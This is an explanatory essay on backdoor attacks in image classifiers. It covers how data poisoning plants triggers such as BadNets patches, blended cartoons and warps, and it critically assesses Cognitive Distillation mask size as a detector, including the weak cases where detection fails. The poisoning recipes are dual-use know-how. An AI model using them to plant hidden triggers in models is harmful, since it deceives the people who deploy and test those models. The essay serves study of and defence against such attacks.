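# Why backdoor correlations tend to be simpler than natural correlations, and why a model uses only part of its trigger

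## What is a backdoor, and what could "simple" mean here?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored classifier for American traffic signs. It recognised clean signs about as well as an unmodified network did, but when they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

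### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering some of the training data and leaving the training procedure alone. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, truck and horse. Suppose an attacker picks 2,500 photographs from the nine classes other than airplane, pastes a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white patch into the corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". When someone trains a network on the whole set in the ordinary way, the network classifies clean photographs normally but classifies a horse with the patch as an airplane.

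The patch is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target class. The 2,500 altered images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set, here 5%, is the poisoning rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly. The attacker needs both to be high, since a victim who saw accuracy fall would discard the model.

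A backdoor attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added around 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of roughly 600,000, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 had success rates close to 100% when 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, were poisoned.

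Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error. With a poisoning rate ρ, that average is (1 − ρ) times the error on clean images plus ρ times the error on poisoned ones, and Li and colleagues accordingly treat poisoned training as two tasks that the network learns side by side. Now consider a poisoned horse. It looks like thousands of other horses whose label is "horse". As Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, pointed out, the network has nothing except the trigger by which to tell the two groups apart. (It could memorise the poisoned images one by one, but that would not carry over to new pictures.)

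The example is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the patch only on real airplanes and leaves their labels alone, so anyone who inspects the data finds nothing mislabelled. This is harder because an airplane's own features already account for its label, so the trigger helps the network less during training. Barni and colleagues added a faint brightness ramp to pictures of one handwritten digit without changing the labels. When they altered 20% of the 4s, the network classified other digits with the ramp as 4s only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when they altered 40%.

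### The forms a trigger can take

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, compared twelve attacks. Six of them cover most of the range:

- BadNets pastes a small patch at a fixed place. The smallest that Gu and colleagues tried was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit, and it failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.
- Blend mixes a second picture faintly into the whole photograph. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon. Each pixel becomes αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original value, k the cartoon's value and α the blend ratio. A low α is hard to see, and success rises with α.
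- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds a periodic signal. For traffic signs they used Δ sin(2πjf/m), where j is the pixel's column, m the image width, f the number of waves and Δ their height. With f = 6 this gives six faint vertical stripes.
- Nashville passes the picture through the Instagram colour filter of that name. The change covers the whole image and depends on what was there before, so there is no fixed pattern to cut out.
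- WaNet bends the picture very slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, apply one smooth displacement field to every poisoned image and add no new content at all.
- Dynamic gives each picture its own trigger. In Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a second network generates the triggers. On CIFAR-10 they worked 99% of the time on the picture they belonged to, while the classifier still recognised 88% of pictures carrying somebody else's trigger.

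When Nguyen and Tran trained networks on WaNet's warped images in the usual way, the attack success rate was high, but the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. To force the networks to learn the warp, Nguyen and Tran added images with other, random warps and kept their correct labels. Huang and colleagues used the WaNet and Dynamic triggers without either attack's special training, so their WaNet networks could rely on the artefacts, which are easier to learn.

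### Triggers as shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which the training pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. By their definition, a shortcut works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Real photographs contain many shortcuts, such as the grass under most cows.

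The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists data poisoning among the deliberate sources of spurious correlations, which are correlations between the label and features irrelevant to the intended task. A backdoor trigger is such a feature. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned training teaches the network to map triggered inputs to the target class whatever the picture shows.

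In the stars and moons example, position predicted the label of every training picture, so the network never needed shape. Here the patch is on only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the network still has to learn what horses and airplanes look like to get the other 95% right. According to Barni and colleagues, the attacker's aim is for the trigger to be a sufficient but not necessary condition for the target class. A successful attack therefore leaves the network with both a backdoor correlation, which links the trigger to the target class, and a natural correlation, which links an object's real features to its class.

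How deeply backdoor and natural correlations differ is debatable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels, and the resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet can behave similarly, answering "tennis ball" when one is added to a picture of something else. If they are right, "backdoor" and "natural" are labels for where a correlation came from. Any difference in simplicity would then come from the triggers attackers tend to choose, and it would be possible to build exceptions.

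### Two claims, one of them a conjecture

Huang and colleagues examined backdoored networks with Cognitive Distillation, a method that searches for the smallest part of an image needed to keep the network's output the same. On poisoned images that part was small, even when the trigger covered the entire image. They concluded that a network uses only part of its trigger. They proposed that this happens because backdoor correlations are simpler than natural ones, so the network does not need to memorise the whole pattern.

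The two claims are not equally well supported. Huang and colleagues infer partial use of the trigger from the masks. They first offer simplicity as a guess at the cause: "We conjecture that this is because backdoor correlations are simpler in nature". By the end of the same section, they count "much simpler" backdoor correlations among their findings, but the only experiment in between tested whether cut-down triggers still work. That experiment is relevant to partial use, but it doesn't compare triggers with objects.

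The conjecture would be circular if "simpler" just meant "fits into fewer pixels", because it would then explain small masks by the fact that they are small. "Simpler" needs another meaning for the conjecture to explain anything.

### Four meanings of "simple"

At least four are in circulation, and each comes with its own measurement.

The most literal meaning of "simple" is that the network needs few pixels. Huang and colleagues measure this with mask size, which they calculate by giving every pixel a value from 0 (discard) to 1 (keep) and adding up the values. The patch in the running example occupies 9 of the 1,024 pixels, so a network that relied on the patch alone would need very few.

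A correlation can also be simple in the sense that a model learns it quickly. The measure is how early in training the error on the relevant examples falls. Li and colleagues mean this kind of simplicity when they call the backdoor task much easier than the clean one.

Simplicity may instead be a property of the decision boundary, the surface that separates classes in the space of possible images. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than one that needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature.

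Finally, a cue can have a strong effect per training example, which is easy to confuse with simplicity. Khaddaj and colleagues define it precisely. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images contain it, where "output" means the margin by which the network favours the given label. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. To estimate it, they put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the half.

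A trigger can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. A cartoon blended over a whole photograph covers all 1,024 pixels, but a single weighted sum of those pixels may be enough to detect it, so the boundary is simple. A trigger could also consist of just two pixels and set off the target class only when exactly one of them is bright, in which case no single straight line separates the inputs that set it off from those that don't.

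A trigger can also be quick to learn without being strong. In one setup, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images. The backdoor worked very well, but the trigger's strength was essentially zero because there were already so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The strength came back when they trained on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50%. Strength therefore depends on how many copies of the trigger are already in the data, and having many copies can make a trigger quick to learn while reducing its strength per example.

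Networks also do not always learn the simplest available boundary. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) constructs a dataset that a single linear boundary could classify, but that also contains more complicated cues. Networks used the linear cue alone when it lay along input directions that their architecture favours, but not always when it lay along other directions. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends partly on the network, and counting linear pieces does not account for this.

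### When part of a trigger is enough

Saying that part of the trigger is enough is different from saying that the model ignores the rest. The difference depends on which pixels are sufficient and which are necessary. A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping only those pixels preserves the model's output, and necessary if removing them changes it.

Suppose the network adds up evidence from the nine-pixel patch, with each pixel contributing one point to "airplane" and three points being enough for it to predict that class. Any three pixels are then sufficient, but no particular three are necessary, because the other six are enough without them. There are 84 ways to choose three pixels out of nine, and a search for the smallest sufficient set will return one of them. That set could be mistaken for the core of the trigger, even though the network responds equally to all nine pixels.

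A different network might have learned three particular pixels and given the other six no weight. The search would return three pixels for that network too.

The answer also depends on what "preserves the output" means. If only the winning class has to stay the same, three pixels are enough in both networks. If the scores have to stay the same, the adding network needs all nine, and the two networks can be told apart. In practice, a search penalises both changes in the output and the size of the mask, so its result falls between these two cases.

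Huang and colleagues contrast their method with Meaningful Perturbations, an older technique that looks for what can be deleted from a picture of a cat so that the network no longer recognizes it as a cat. Their method looks for the minimal sufficient pattern, so a small mask is evidence that a small part of the image is enough for the network's prediction. To show that the network ignores the other pixels, one would have to alter them while the kept part is missing or weakened and check whether the score for the target class changes.

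## How does an explanation mask find the part of an image a network relies on?

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to keep some and discard the rest, which is too many to try. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) note in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that computing an exactly minimal sufficient set of pixels is intractable. Cognitive Distillation instead lets each mask value be any number from 0 to 1. A slight change to the mask then changes the network's output slightly, so Huang and colleagues can improve a mask step by step with gradient descent. Gradient descent is also used to train networks, but here the network's weights stay fixed and only the mask changes.

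### The objective

For an image x and a trained network f, the method searches for the mask m that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m),

where x′ is the masked image:

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ.

The symbol ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and δ is a random colour. The masked image shows the original pixel where the mask value is 1 and the random colour where it is 0. A value of 0.3 gives a blend of 30% original and 70% random colour. Each pixel has one mask value, which applies to its red, green and blue channels.

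The first term measures how much masking changes the network's output, by summing the absolute differences between the components of the two outputs. Increases and decreases count equally, so there is a penalty even when a masked image of a horse scores higher for "horse" than the original. The second term is the mask size multiplied by α, which sets the penalty per pixel. The third term is β times the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring mask values differ.

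The objective uses the network's own output on the unmasked image as the target, whether or not that output is correct, so it needs no labels. A defender can therefore run the method on a whole training set without knowing which images are poisoned or which class the attacker chose.

Huang and colleagues use two versions of "output". In one, they match the logits, which are the scores the network gives each class (ten on CIFAR-10) before converting them to probabilities. In the other, they match the deep features, which are the activations of the last convolutional layer. Matching the features exactly is stricter because the network computes the logits from them. Identical features guarantee identical logits, but different features can also produce the same logits. A mask that matches features may therefore have to keep details of the image that don't affect the class.

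In each optimisation step, the program draws a colour, builds the masked image, runs the network on it, computes the three terms and adjusts the mask values in the direction that lowers their sum. Huang and colleagues take 100 such steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1. A scaled tanh function keeps the mask values between 0 and 1. They set β to 10. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, α is 0.01 with logits and 0.001 with features. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, both α values are ten times smaller, because the images have 49 times as many pixels and the same penalty per pixel would add up to a much larger total. For classifiers of facial attributes, they use an α of 0.001, a β of 1,000 and 300 steps.

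### Why removed pixels get a random colour

Multiplying the image by the mask would be simpler, but this paints removed pixels black, so a pixel that is already black looks the same whether the mask keeps it or not. Removing that pixel leaves the output unchanged and avoids the penalty α, so the search always removes it, however much the network depends on it.

Huang and colleagues show this failure with the BadNets trigger, a small black-and-white grid. With black fill, the mask kept the grid's white pixels and left out the dark ones. It also left out the dark parts of horses and peacocks in clean pictures.

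Any other fixed colour would cause the same problem for pixels of that colour, so Cognitive Distillation draws a new colour at every step. A removed black pixel might turn green in one step and pink in the next. If the network relies on that pixel being dark, the output changes and the first term rises. With this fill, the masks also revealed the black part of the grid. Each step uses a single colour everywhere, so the removed area is always flat, and only its colour changes between steps.

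### What the smoothness term adds

An isolated kept pixel in the mask differs from all four of its neighbours, while each kept pixel in a two-by-two block differs from only two. Total variation is therefore lower for a compact region than for the same number of scattered pixels, so the search tends to keep a pixel whose neighbours matter even if the network doesn't need it.

With the smoothness term, the masks on clean images trace the shape of the main object. Huang and colleagues found that a larger β gives smoother masks, which match human understanding better, and a smaller β gives sparser ones. Some of a mask's resemblance to the object therefore comes from the smoothness term rather than the network. However, values of β between 1 and 100 made little difference to how well mask size separated poisoned images from clean ones.

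### Four pixels and a price

To see what mask size measures, suppose a network has a single output, to which four pixels contribute 0.05, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. Let α be 0.01, and ignore smoothness and the random fill. Keeping a pixel adds a penalty of 0.01. Dropping it adds a penalty equal to its contribution, because the output falls by that amount.

| Pixel's contribution | Cost of dropping it | Cost of keeping it | Cheaper choice |
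|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Keep |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Keep |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Drop |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Drop |

The mask keeps only the first two pixels, so its size is 2 and the total loss is 0.026. Keeping all four would give a loss of 0.04, and dropping all four would give 0.076. Partial mask values don't lower the loss here. If a half-kept pixel contributes half as much, its loss is halfway between the values in the two columns, so either keeping or dropping it fully is always at least as good.

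Changing the per-pixel penalty α changes the size of the mask even if the network stays the same. With an α of 0.004, three pixels stay, and with an α of 0.03, only one does. If α stays at 0.01 but the output triples, the contributions become 0.15, 0.06, 0.015 and 0.003, and three pixels stay. Tripling all the scores of a real classifier would change none of its decisions, because the same score would still be highest. Mask size thus depends on α and on the scale of the outputs, so it is not a direct measure of how complex a correlation is.

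Comparing two images in the same network at the same α is safer than comparing two networks, although the scale of the scores can also vary between images. The absolute size of the masks still depends on α. Huang and colleagues advise choosing α so that the extracted pattern focuses on the main object, which means the user partly sets the size of the clean masks in advance.

A different problem arises when the evidence is spread thinly over many pixels. Suppose that a trigger covers all 1,024 pixels and each adds 0.009 to the output. Together they add about 9.2, which could easily decide the class. But each pixel adds less than the penalty for keeping it, so in this additive setting the search discards them all. The mask size is then 0, even though the network uses the whole trigger. Real networks do not simply add up pixels, and losing an entire trigger would often change the other scores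 as well, which increases the penalty for dropping it. Still, a small mask is evidence of a small sufficient pattern only if the masked image keeps the original output, which the objective encourages but does not guarantee.

A mask's size can also be low because the whole mask is faint. If all 1,024 mask values were 0.1, their sum would be 102.4, about the same as for 102 fully kept pixels and 922 discarded ones. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, warn that dimming the whole picture can often satisfy a penalty on the sum of the mask values without selecting anything. The smoothness term does not prevent this, since a uniform mask is perfectly smooth. Dimming works when the network responds almost as strongly to a faint version of a pattern as to the full one. A low mask size would then reflect the network's response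 to a faint trigger, which is different from needing only a few of the trigger's pixels.

There are ways to avoid both difficulties. Formby and colleagues replace the size penalty with one that pushes the mask values towards a target distribution, in which most values lie near 0 or 1. Extremal Perturbations, a 2019 method that *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) places in the same lineage, fixes the area of the mask in advance. One can then measure how well the best mask covering, say, 5% of the image preserves the output, and repeat this for 10% and 20%. The resulting curve is more informative than the single mask size found with one penalty weight.

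### How Cognitive Distillation differs from older methods

Huang and colleagues compare their objective with those of three older methods. All four methods alter an image and measure the effect on the network's output, but they optimise different quantities.

| Method | What it minimises | Unit of analysis | Does it need a class label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | Change in the whole output, plus mask size and roughness | One image | No |
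| Meaningful Perturbation | Score of one class, plus the amount deleted and the mask's roughness | One image and one class | Yes, but the predicted class will do |
| LIME | Error of a simple stand-in model near the image, plus that model's complexity | One image and one class | Yes, but the predicted class will do |
| Neural Cleanse | Error in moving clean images into one class, plus mask size | Many images, one class at a time | Yes, and it tries every class in turn |

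Meaningful Perturbation is the closest relative. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a "deletion game", in which the search removes as little as possible while making the score of a chosen class c collapse. In its basic form, it minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x′),

where f_c is the score for class c and λ is the price of deletion. The removed area becomes a constant colour, noise or a blur. Deletion and preservation can give very different answers about the same network. In the nine-pixel network from the previous section, three trigger pixels are enough to preserve the class, but a deletion has to remove seven to change it.

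Fong and Vedaldi also define a "preservation game", which is closer to Cognitive Distillation. It minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x′) to find a small part of the image that keeps the score high. The two methods still differ because any increase in the score improves the preservation game's objective, while Cognitive Distillation's objective is to reproduce the original output. For example, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found that a network classified part of a washbasin photograph with a confidence of 0.757, but the whole photograph with only 0.6. The preservation game would favour that part, while Cognitive Distillation would count the extra confidence as an error.

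Huang and colleagues also object that Meaningful Perturbation can detect a poisoned sample only if someone already knows the backdoor label. This objection seems weak for a single image, because a user can choose the class the network predicts, which is the backdoor label when the trigger works.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), tests random masks instead of optimising one. It divides an image into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out random selections of them. It records the network's probability for one class each time, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model gives each patch a weight for or against the class. The resulting map can't show detail finer than a patch, and the linear model fits poorly if the patches interact strongly.

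Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the presence or absence of patches can't explain a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The Nashville colour filter is the same kind of cue. Cognitive Distillation masks single pixels, so it can at least show that a few tinted pixels are enough for the model's prediction. But the mask keeps or removes a pixel's tint and content together, so we can't tell from the mask alone which of the two mattered.

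Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers instead of explaining images. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), optimise a pattern Δ together with a mask that says where Δ overwrites the picture. For a suspected target class y, they minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x, where ℓ is the classification error. They adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class y, repeat the search for every class, and flag a class whose mask is unusually small. This takes longer the more classes there are: for a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the full search took 5.2 hours. The cost of Cognitive Distillation depends on the number of images instead.

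Neural Cleanse gives stronger evidence in one way, because it finds a single pattern that has to work on nearly all the images, while a Cognitive Distillation mask only has to work on its own image.

Both methods penalise mask size, so it is hard to tell why a mask from either one is small. On another face-recognition network, Wang and colleagues planted a trigger of 576 pixels and recovered one with a mask size of 171. They suggest that such differences arise because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the size penalty prunes redundant pixels. Only the first reason concerns what the network learned.

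### What a mask can and cannot establish

If a masked image keeps the original output, the kept pattern was enough in that image, with that fill. Other patterns may be enough too, as in the nine-pixel network. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) treats a set of regions as sufficient if it retains at least 90% of the original score while the rest of the picture is blurred. An image often has several minimal sets, so the method collects as many as it can find. A gradient search returns only one mask, and a different starting point or size penalty could lead to another, so the mask's position is weaker evidence than its existence.

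The kept pixels also might not be enough with different surroundings. Even restoring more of the original picture can change the network's answer. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a network classified as "ladybug", the same class as the full photograph. Adding at most 20 more pixels from that photograph changed the answer to "adolescent newt". Networks respond to combinations of pixels, so a pattern that works on a flat background may fail on a real one, and the only way to find out is to test it there.

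The number of pixels needed also depends heavily on what counts as "enough". In the washbasin photograph, a very small set of pixels preserved the predicted class, but with a confidence of 0.04 instead of 0.6. Kelly and Chockler needed 82% of the image to reproduce the original confidence and meet their stricter definition, which also requires the set to be necessary. Cognitive Distillation penalizes differences in the scores, not just a change in the winning class. This avoids the most extreme cases, but α determines how much the scores can still differ.

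A mask can also exploit quirks of the network. Fong and Vedaldi found that a simple deletion search drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and that another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. Both changes lowered the network's score, but not by removing the object. To prevent this, they shifted the mask slightly at random, learned it at low resolution and added a smoothness term. Cognitive Distillation also uses the smoothness term, and its changing colours make it harder for a mask to rely on one particular contrast. But it learns a separate value for every pixel, so fine patterns can still form.

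### Masked images are unlike the training images

A photograph mostly covered in one colour looks like nothing in CIFAR-10. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every masked image in their experiments fell outside the networks' training distribution. A network's response to such images may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how masking can mislead. Their network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still fully visible. Masking biased predictions towards one class, and this "missingness bias" varied strongly with the share of the image they removed. This is a concern for any method that looks for the smallest sufficient pattern, because such a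 method removes as much of the image as it can.

For backdoors, this kind of bias could produce small masks that have nothing to do with the trigger. If the flat fill colour alone pushes a network towards "airplane", then any image the network classifies as an airplane, poisoned or clean, needs only a few of its pixels to keep that classification. In the extreme case, as Kelly and Chockler point out, the fully masked image already gets the original class, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. Comparing poisoned images with clean images of the target class provides a simple control. If both have small masks, the fill may be responsible, but if only the poisoned images do, this explanation fails.

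The choice of fill also affects the tests researchers use to check explanations. Many of these tests remove pixels in order of supposed importance and track how the network's score changes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) rated the reliability of one such test on satellite images. When the most important areas were removed first, reliability was 0.64 with a mean-value fill, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with a uniform fill. Removing the least important areas first raised the figure for the mean-value fill to 0.75. For transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) includes an option that needs no fill because it blocks the chosen patches inside the network's attention computation. Huang and colleagues could not use this option because all the networks they examined are convolutional.

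A mask can do well on such a test without being as small as it could be. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares a tight mask with a needlessly large one on the same synthetic picture of a digit. An insertion test, which adds pixels back and rewards a quick rise in the score, gave them 0.981 and 0.986. A deletion test gave both 0.118. Only a measure with an explicit penalty for size distinguished them, and using such a penalty again requires choosing its weight.

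Researchers have also tried to remove the bias. Formby and colleagues fill the gaps with noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast, and they train the classifier on both masked and unmasked images so that masked ones become familiar. This suits building a new classifier better than investigating a backdoor, because further training could weaken or change the backdoor, and the masks would then describe a different network from the one under suspicion. Sridhar and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and add a small linear correction to its scores, fitted so that predictions on masked images agree with those on the full ones. For ten classes the correction has only 110 adjustable numbers, and on medical data it often did as well as retraining or better. It could be added to a backdoored network, but it changes the scale of the scores, so anyone who combined it with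 Cognitive Distillation would have to choose α again.

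## What do the masks show in backdoored networks?

Huang and colleagues first looked at individual masks. They trained eleven ResNet-18 networks (18-layer convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10, each with a different attack and a poisoning rate of 5%. They extracted masks for poisoned training images from each network and, for comparison, the mask of a clean image from the BadNets network.

### The mask pictures

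The mask on the clean image was large and covered the main object, so a backdoored network seems to classify clean images by their content.

In three of the attacks, BadNets, Dynamic and Trojan, the trigger occupies only a patch or some scattered pixels. Trojan stamps a small watermark on the picture. The masks for these attacks marked the key part of the trigger, which is a useful check on the method because the trigger's position is known.

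The other eight attacks, including Blend, SIG, Nashville and WaNet, alter the whole image. DFST restyles the picture with a generative network, and Smooth uses a trigger that leaves few traces in the image's frequencies. FC adds noise computed by an optimiser, and CL adds both this kind of noise and a patch. The masks for these attacks shrank to faint, scattered pixels away from the object, whereas a network that used the whole trigger would be expected to produce a mask covering most of the image. Huang and colleagues concluded that the network ignores the object and a large part of the trigger.

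CL is weak evidence for this conclusion. Huang and colleagues count it among the full-image attacks here, but group it with the patch attacks in a later experiment. A small mask on a CL image may simply mark the patch.

A "small" mask can still cover much of the image. To prepare cut-down triggers for a retraining test, Huang and colleagues kept every pixel with a mask value above 0.05. For the eight full-image attacks, this left about 40% of the image, or roughly 400 of the 1,024 pixels. Many of the mask values must therefore have been low but not zero. A network that responds to a faint version of its trigger would produce a mask like this even if it used the trigger over a wide area.

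Another weakness of the pictures is that the clean mask came from the BadNets network, while most of the poisoned masks came from other networks, whose outputs may be on a different scale.

### Turning mask size into a detector

Huang and colleagues then used mask size to detect poisoned images. Their rule flags an image if its mask size is at or below a threshold t. A defender who is screening training data can look at all the mask sizes and set t well below their mean or median. For images that arrive after training, the defender needs a small set of confirmed clean images, whose mask sizes have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threshold is then

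t = μ − γσ,

where a larger γ means that the detector flags fewer images.

Detection accuracy tests the claim about small masks on thousands of images instead of a few examples, and it compares poisoned and clean images within the same network. The main measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random poisoned image has a smaller mask than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it only reflects how the masks rank by size. It doesn't measure how small they are or where they lie, so the claim that they drift away from the object still rests on the pictures.

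A very high AUROC is also evidence that the fill colour alone doesn't produce the small masks. If it did, clean images of the target class, about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, would have small masks too. If their masks were as small as those of poisoned images and all other masks were larger, AUROC would be about 95%. On ResNet-18 it was at least 99.9% for six of the eleven attacks, so the fill colour can't be the whole explanation for those attacks. For WaNet it was 95.71%, so the fill colour alone might explain the small masks.

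### Detection across 64 networks

The full experiment covered twelve attacks, six architectures and three datasets, but not every combination. Huang and colleagues ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 with five architectures each, for 55 networks in total. They ran only BadNets on the German traffic signs, with the same five architectures. They ran BadNets and ISSBA on the 200-class subset of ImageNet, with two architectures. ISSBA hides a different invisible pattern in each image.

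With logits as the output, mask size averaged an AUROC of 96.45% on the training sets and 94.90% on the test sets. The best of the five older detectors, Frequency, averaged 84.62% and 82.51%. Frequency is a classifier that learns to recognise triggers from an image's frequency content. Huang and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10, but this hardly affects the comparison, because mask size averaged 95.55% and 93.58% over the same eleven attacks.

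Older detectors did better than mask size on some attacks. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same, reached 97.89% against BadNets on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.03% for mask size. But STRIP fell to 51.62% against Nashville, and Frequency fell to 51.32% against Smooth, while mask size never averaged below 88.96% for any attack on the training sets. This consistency is better evidence than the high average that triggers share a property.

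Matching deep features instead of logits gave lower averages, 92.66% and 91.74%, perhaps because those masks also have to keep details that don't affect the class.

AUROC fell most between training and test images for CL, from 98.75% to 85.31%. This is probably partly because the attack sometimes fails, and there is no reason to expect a small mask when the trigger doesn't work. On GoogLeNet, the CL trigger worked on only 53.6% of test images, and AUROC was 65.27%.

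Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. Detection stayed good at every rate, though it declined slightly above 5% for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet.

### What the averages hide

Results varied a lot between architectures. These are the AUROCs on the CIFAR-10 training set, in per cent:

| Architecture | BadNets | Blend | Mean of eleven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100.00 | 99.92 | 99.13 |
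| MobileNetV2 | 99.73 | 98.40 | 96.57 |
| VGG-16 | 99.98 | 97.46 | 95.92 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.34 | 73.66 | 95.79 |
| PreActResNet-101 | 74.10 | 97.89 | 90.33 |

ResNet-18, the architecture behind the mask pictures, had the highest mean of the five. The pictures therefore show the effect where it is clearest.

The size of the masks seems to depend on the combination of trigger and architecture. PreActResNet-101 reached only 74.10% on BadNets but 97.89% on Blend, while GoogLeNet has the opposite pattern. A failed attack doesn't easily explain the 74.10%, because the trigger worked on every test image.

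The measurement might be at fault. Huang and colleagues used the same penalty per pixel, α, for all the CIFAR-10 networks, even though the right value depends on the scale of a network's outputs. Feature matching is a partial check because it uses a different output and a different α. With it, AUROC for Blend on GoogLeNet rose from 73.66% to 88.62%, so the output and penalty account for a good part of that weak result. For BadNets on PreActResNet-101, AUROC fell further, to 67.69%.

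Huang and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to test images, setting γ to 1 and estimating the mean and standard deviation from 1% of the clean training set. On ResNet-18, the detector flagged 100% of the images with the BadNets trigger and 14.54% of the clean ones. On PreActResNet-101, it flagged 44.00% of the triggered images and 14.68% of the clean ones. Unusually small masks were thus about three times as common among triggered images as among clean ones in that network, but most triggered images did not have one, even though the trigger was only a small patch.

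### Why precision is a harder test

AUROC can be high even when most of the flagged images are clean. In the CIFAR-10 training set with 2,500 poisoned and 47,500 clean images, a detector that flags 90% of the poisoned images and 10% of the clean ones would make 2,250 correct detections and 4,750 false alarms. Its recall, the share of poisoned images it finds, would be 90%, but its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, would be only 32%.

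Loosening the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision over all levels of recall. When 5% of the images are poisoned, a random ranking gets an AUPRC of about 5%, compared with an AUROC of 50%. AUPRC is high only if almost all of the smallest masks belong to poisoned images.

Averaged over the networks, mask size had an AUPRC of 76.78% on the training sets and 71.69% on the test sets. The best of the older detectors in this comparison, which did not include Frequency, was activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in a network's deep features. It reached 51.96% and 38.2%. Mask size therefore still has a clear lead, but its weak cases look much weaker:

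| Attack and architecture (CIFAR-10, training set) | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet-18 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| WaNet, GoogLeNet | 99.62% | 94.16% |
| WaNet, ResNet-18 | 95.71% | 37.00% |
| BadNets, PreActResNet-101 | 74.10% | 12.78% |
| Blend, GoogLeNet | 73.66% | 9.30% |

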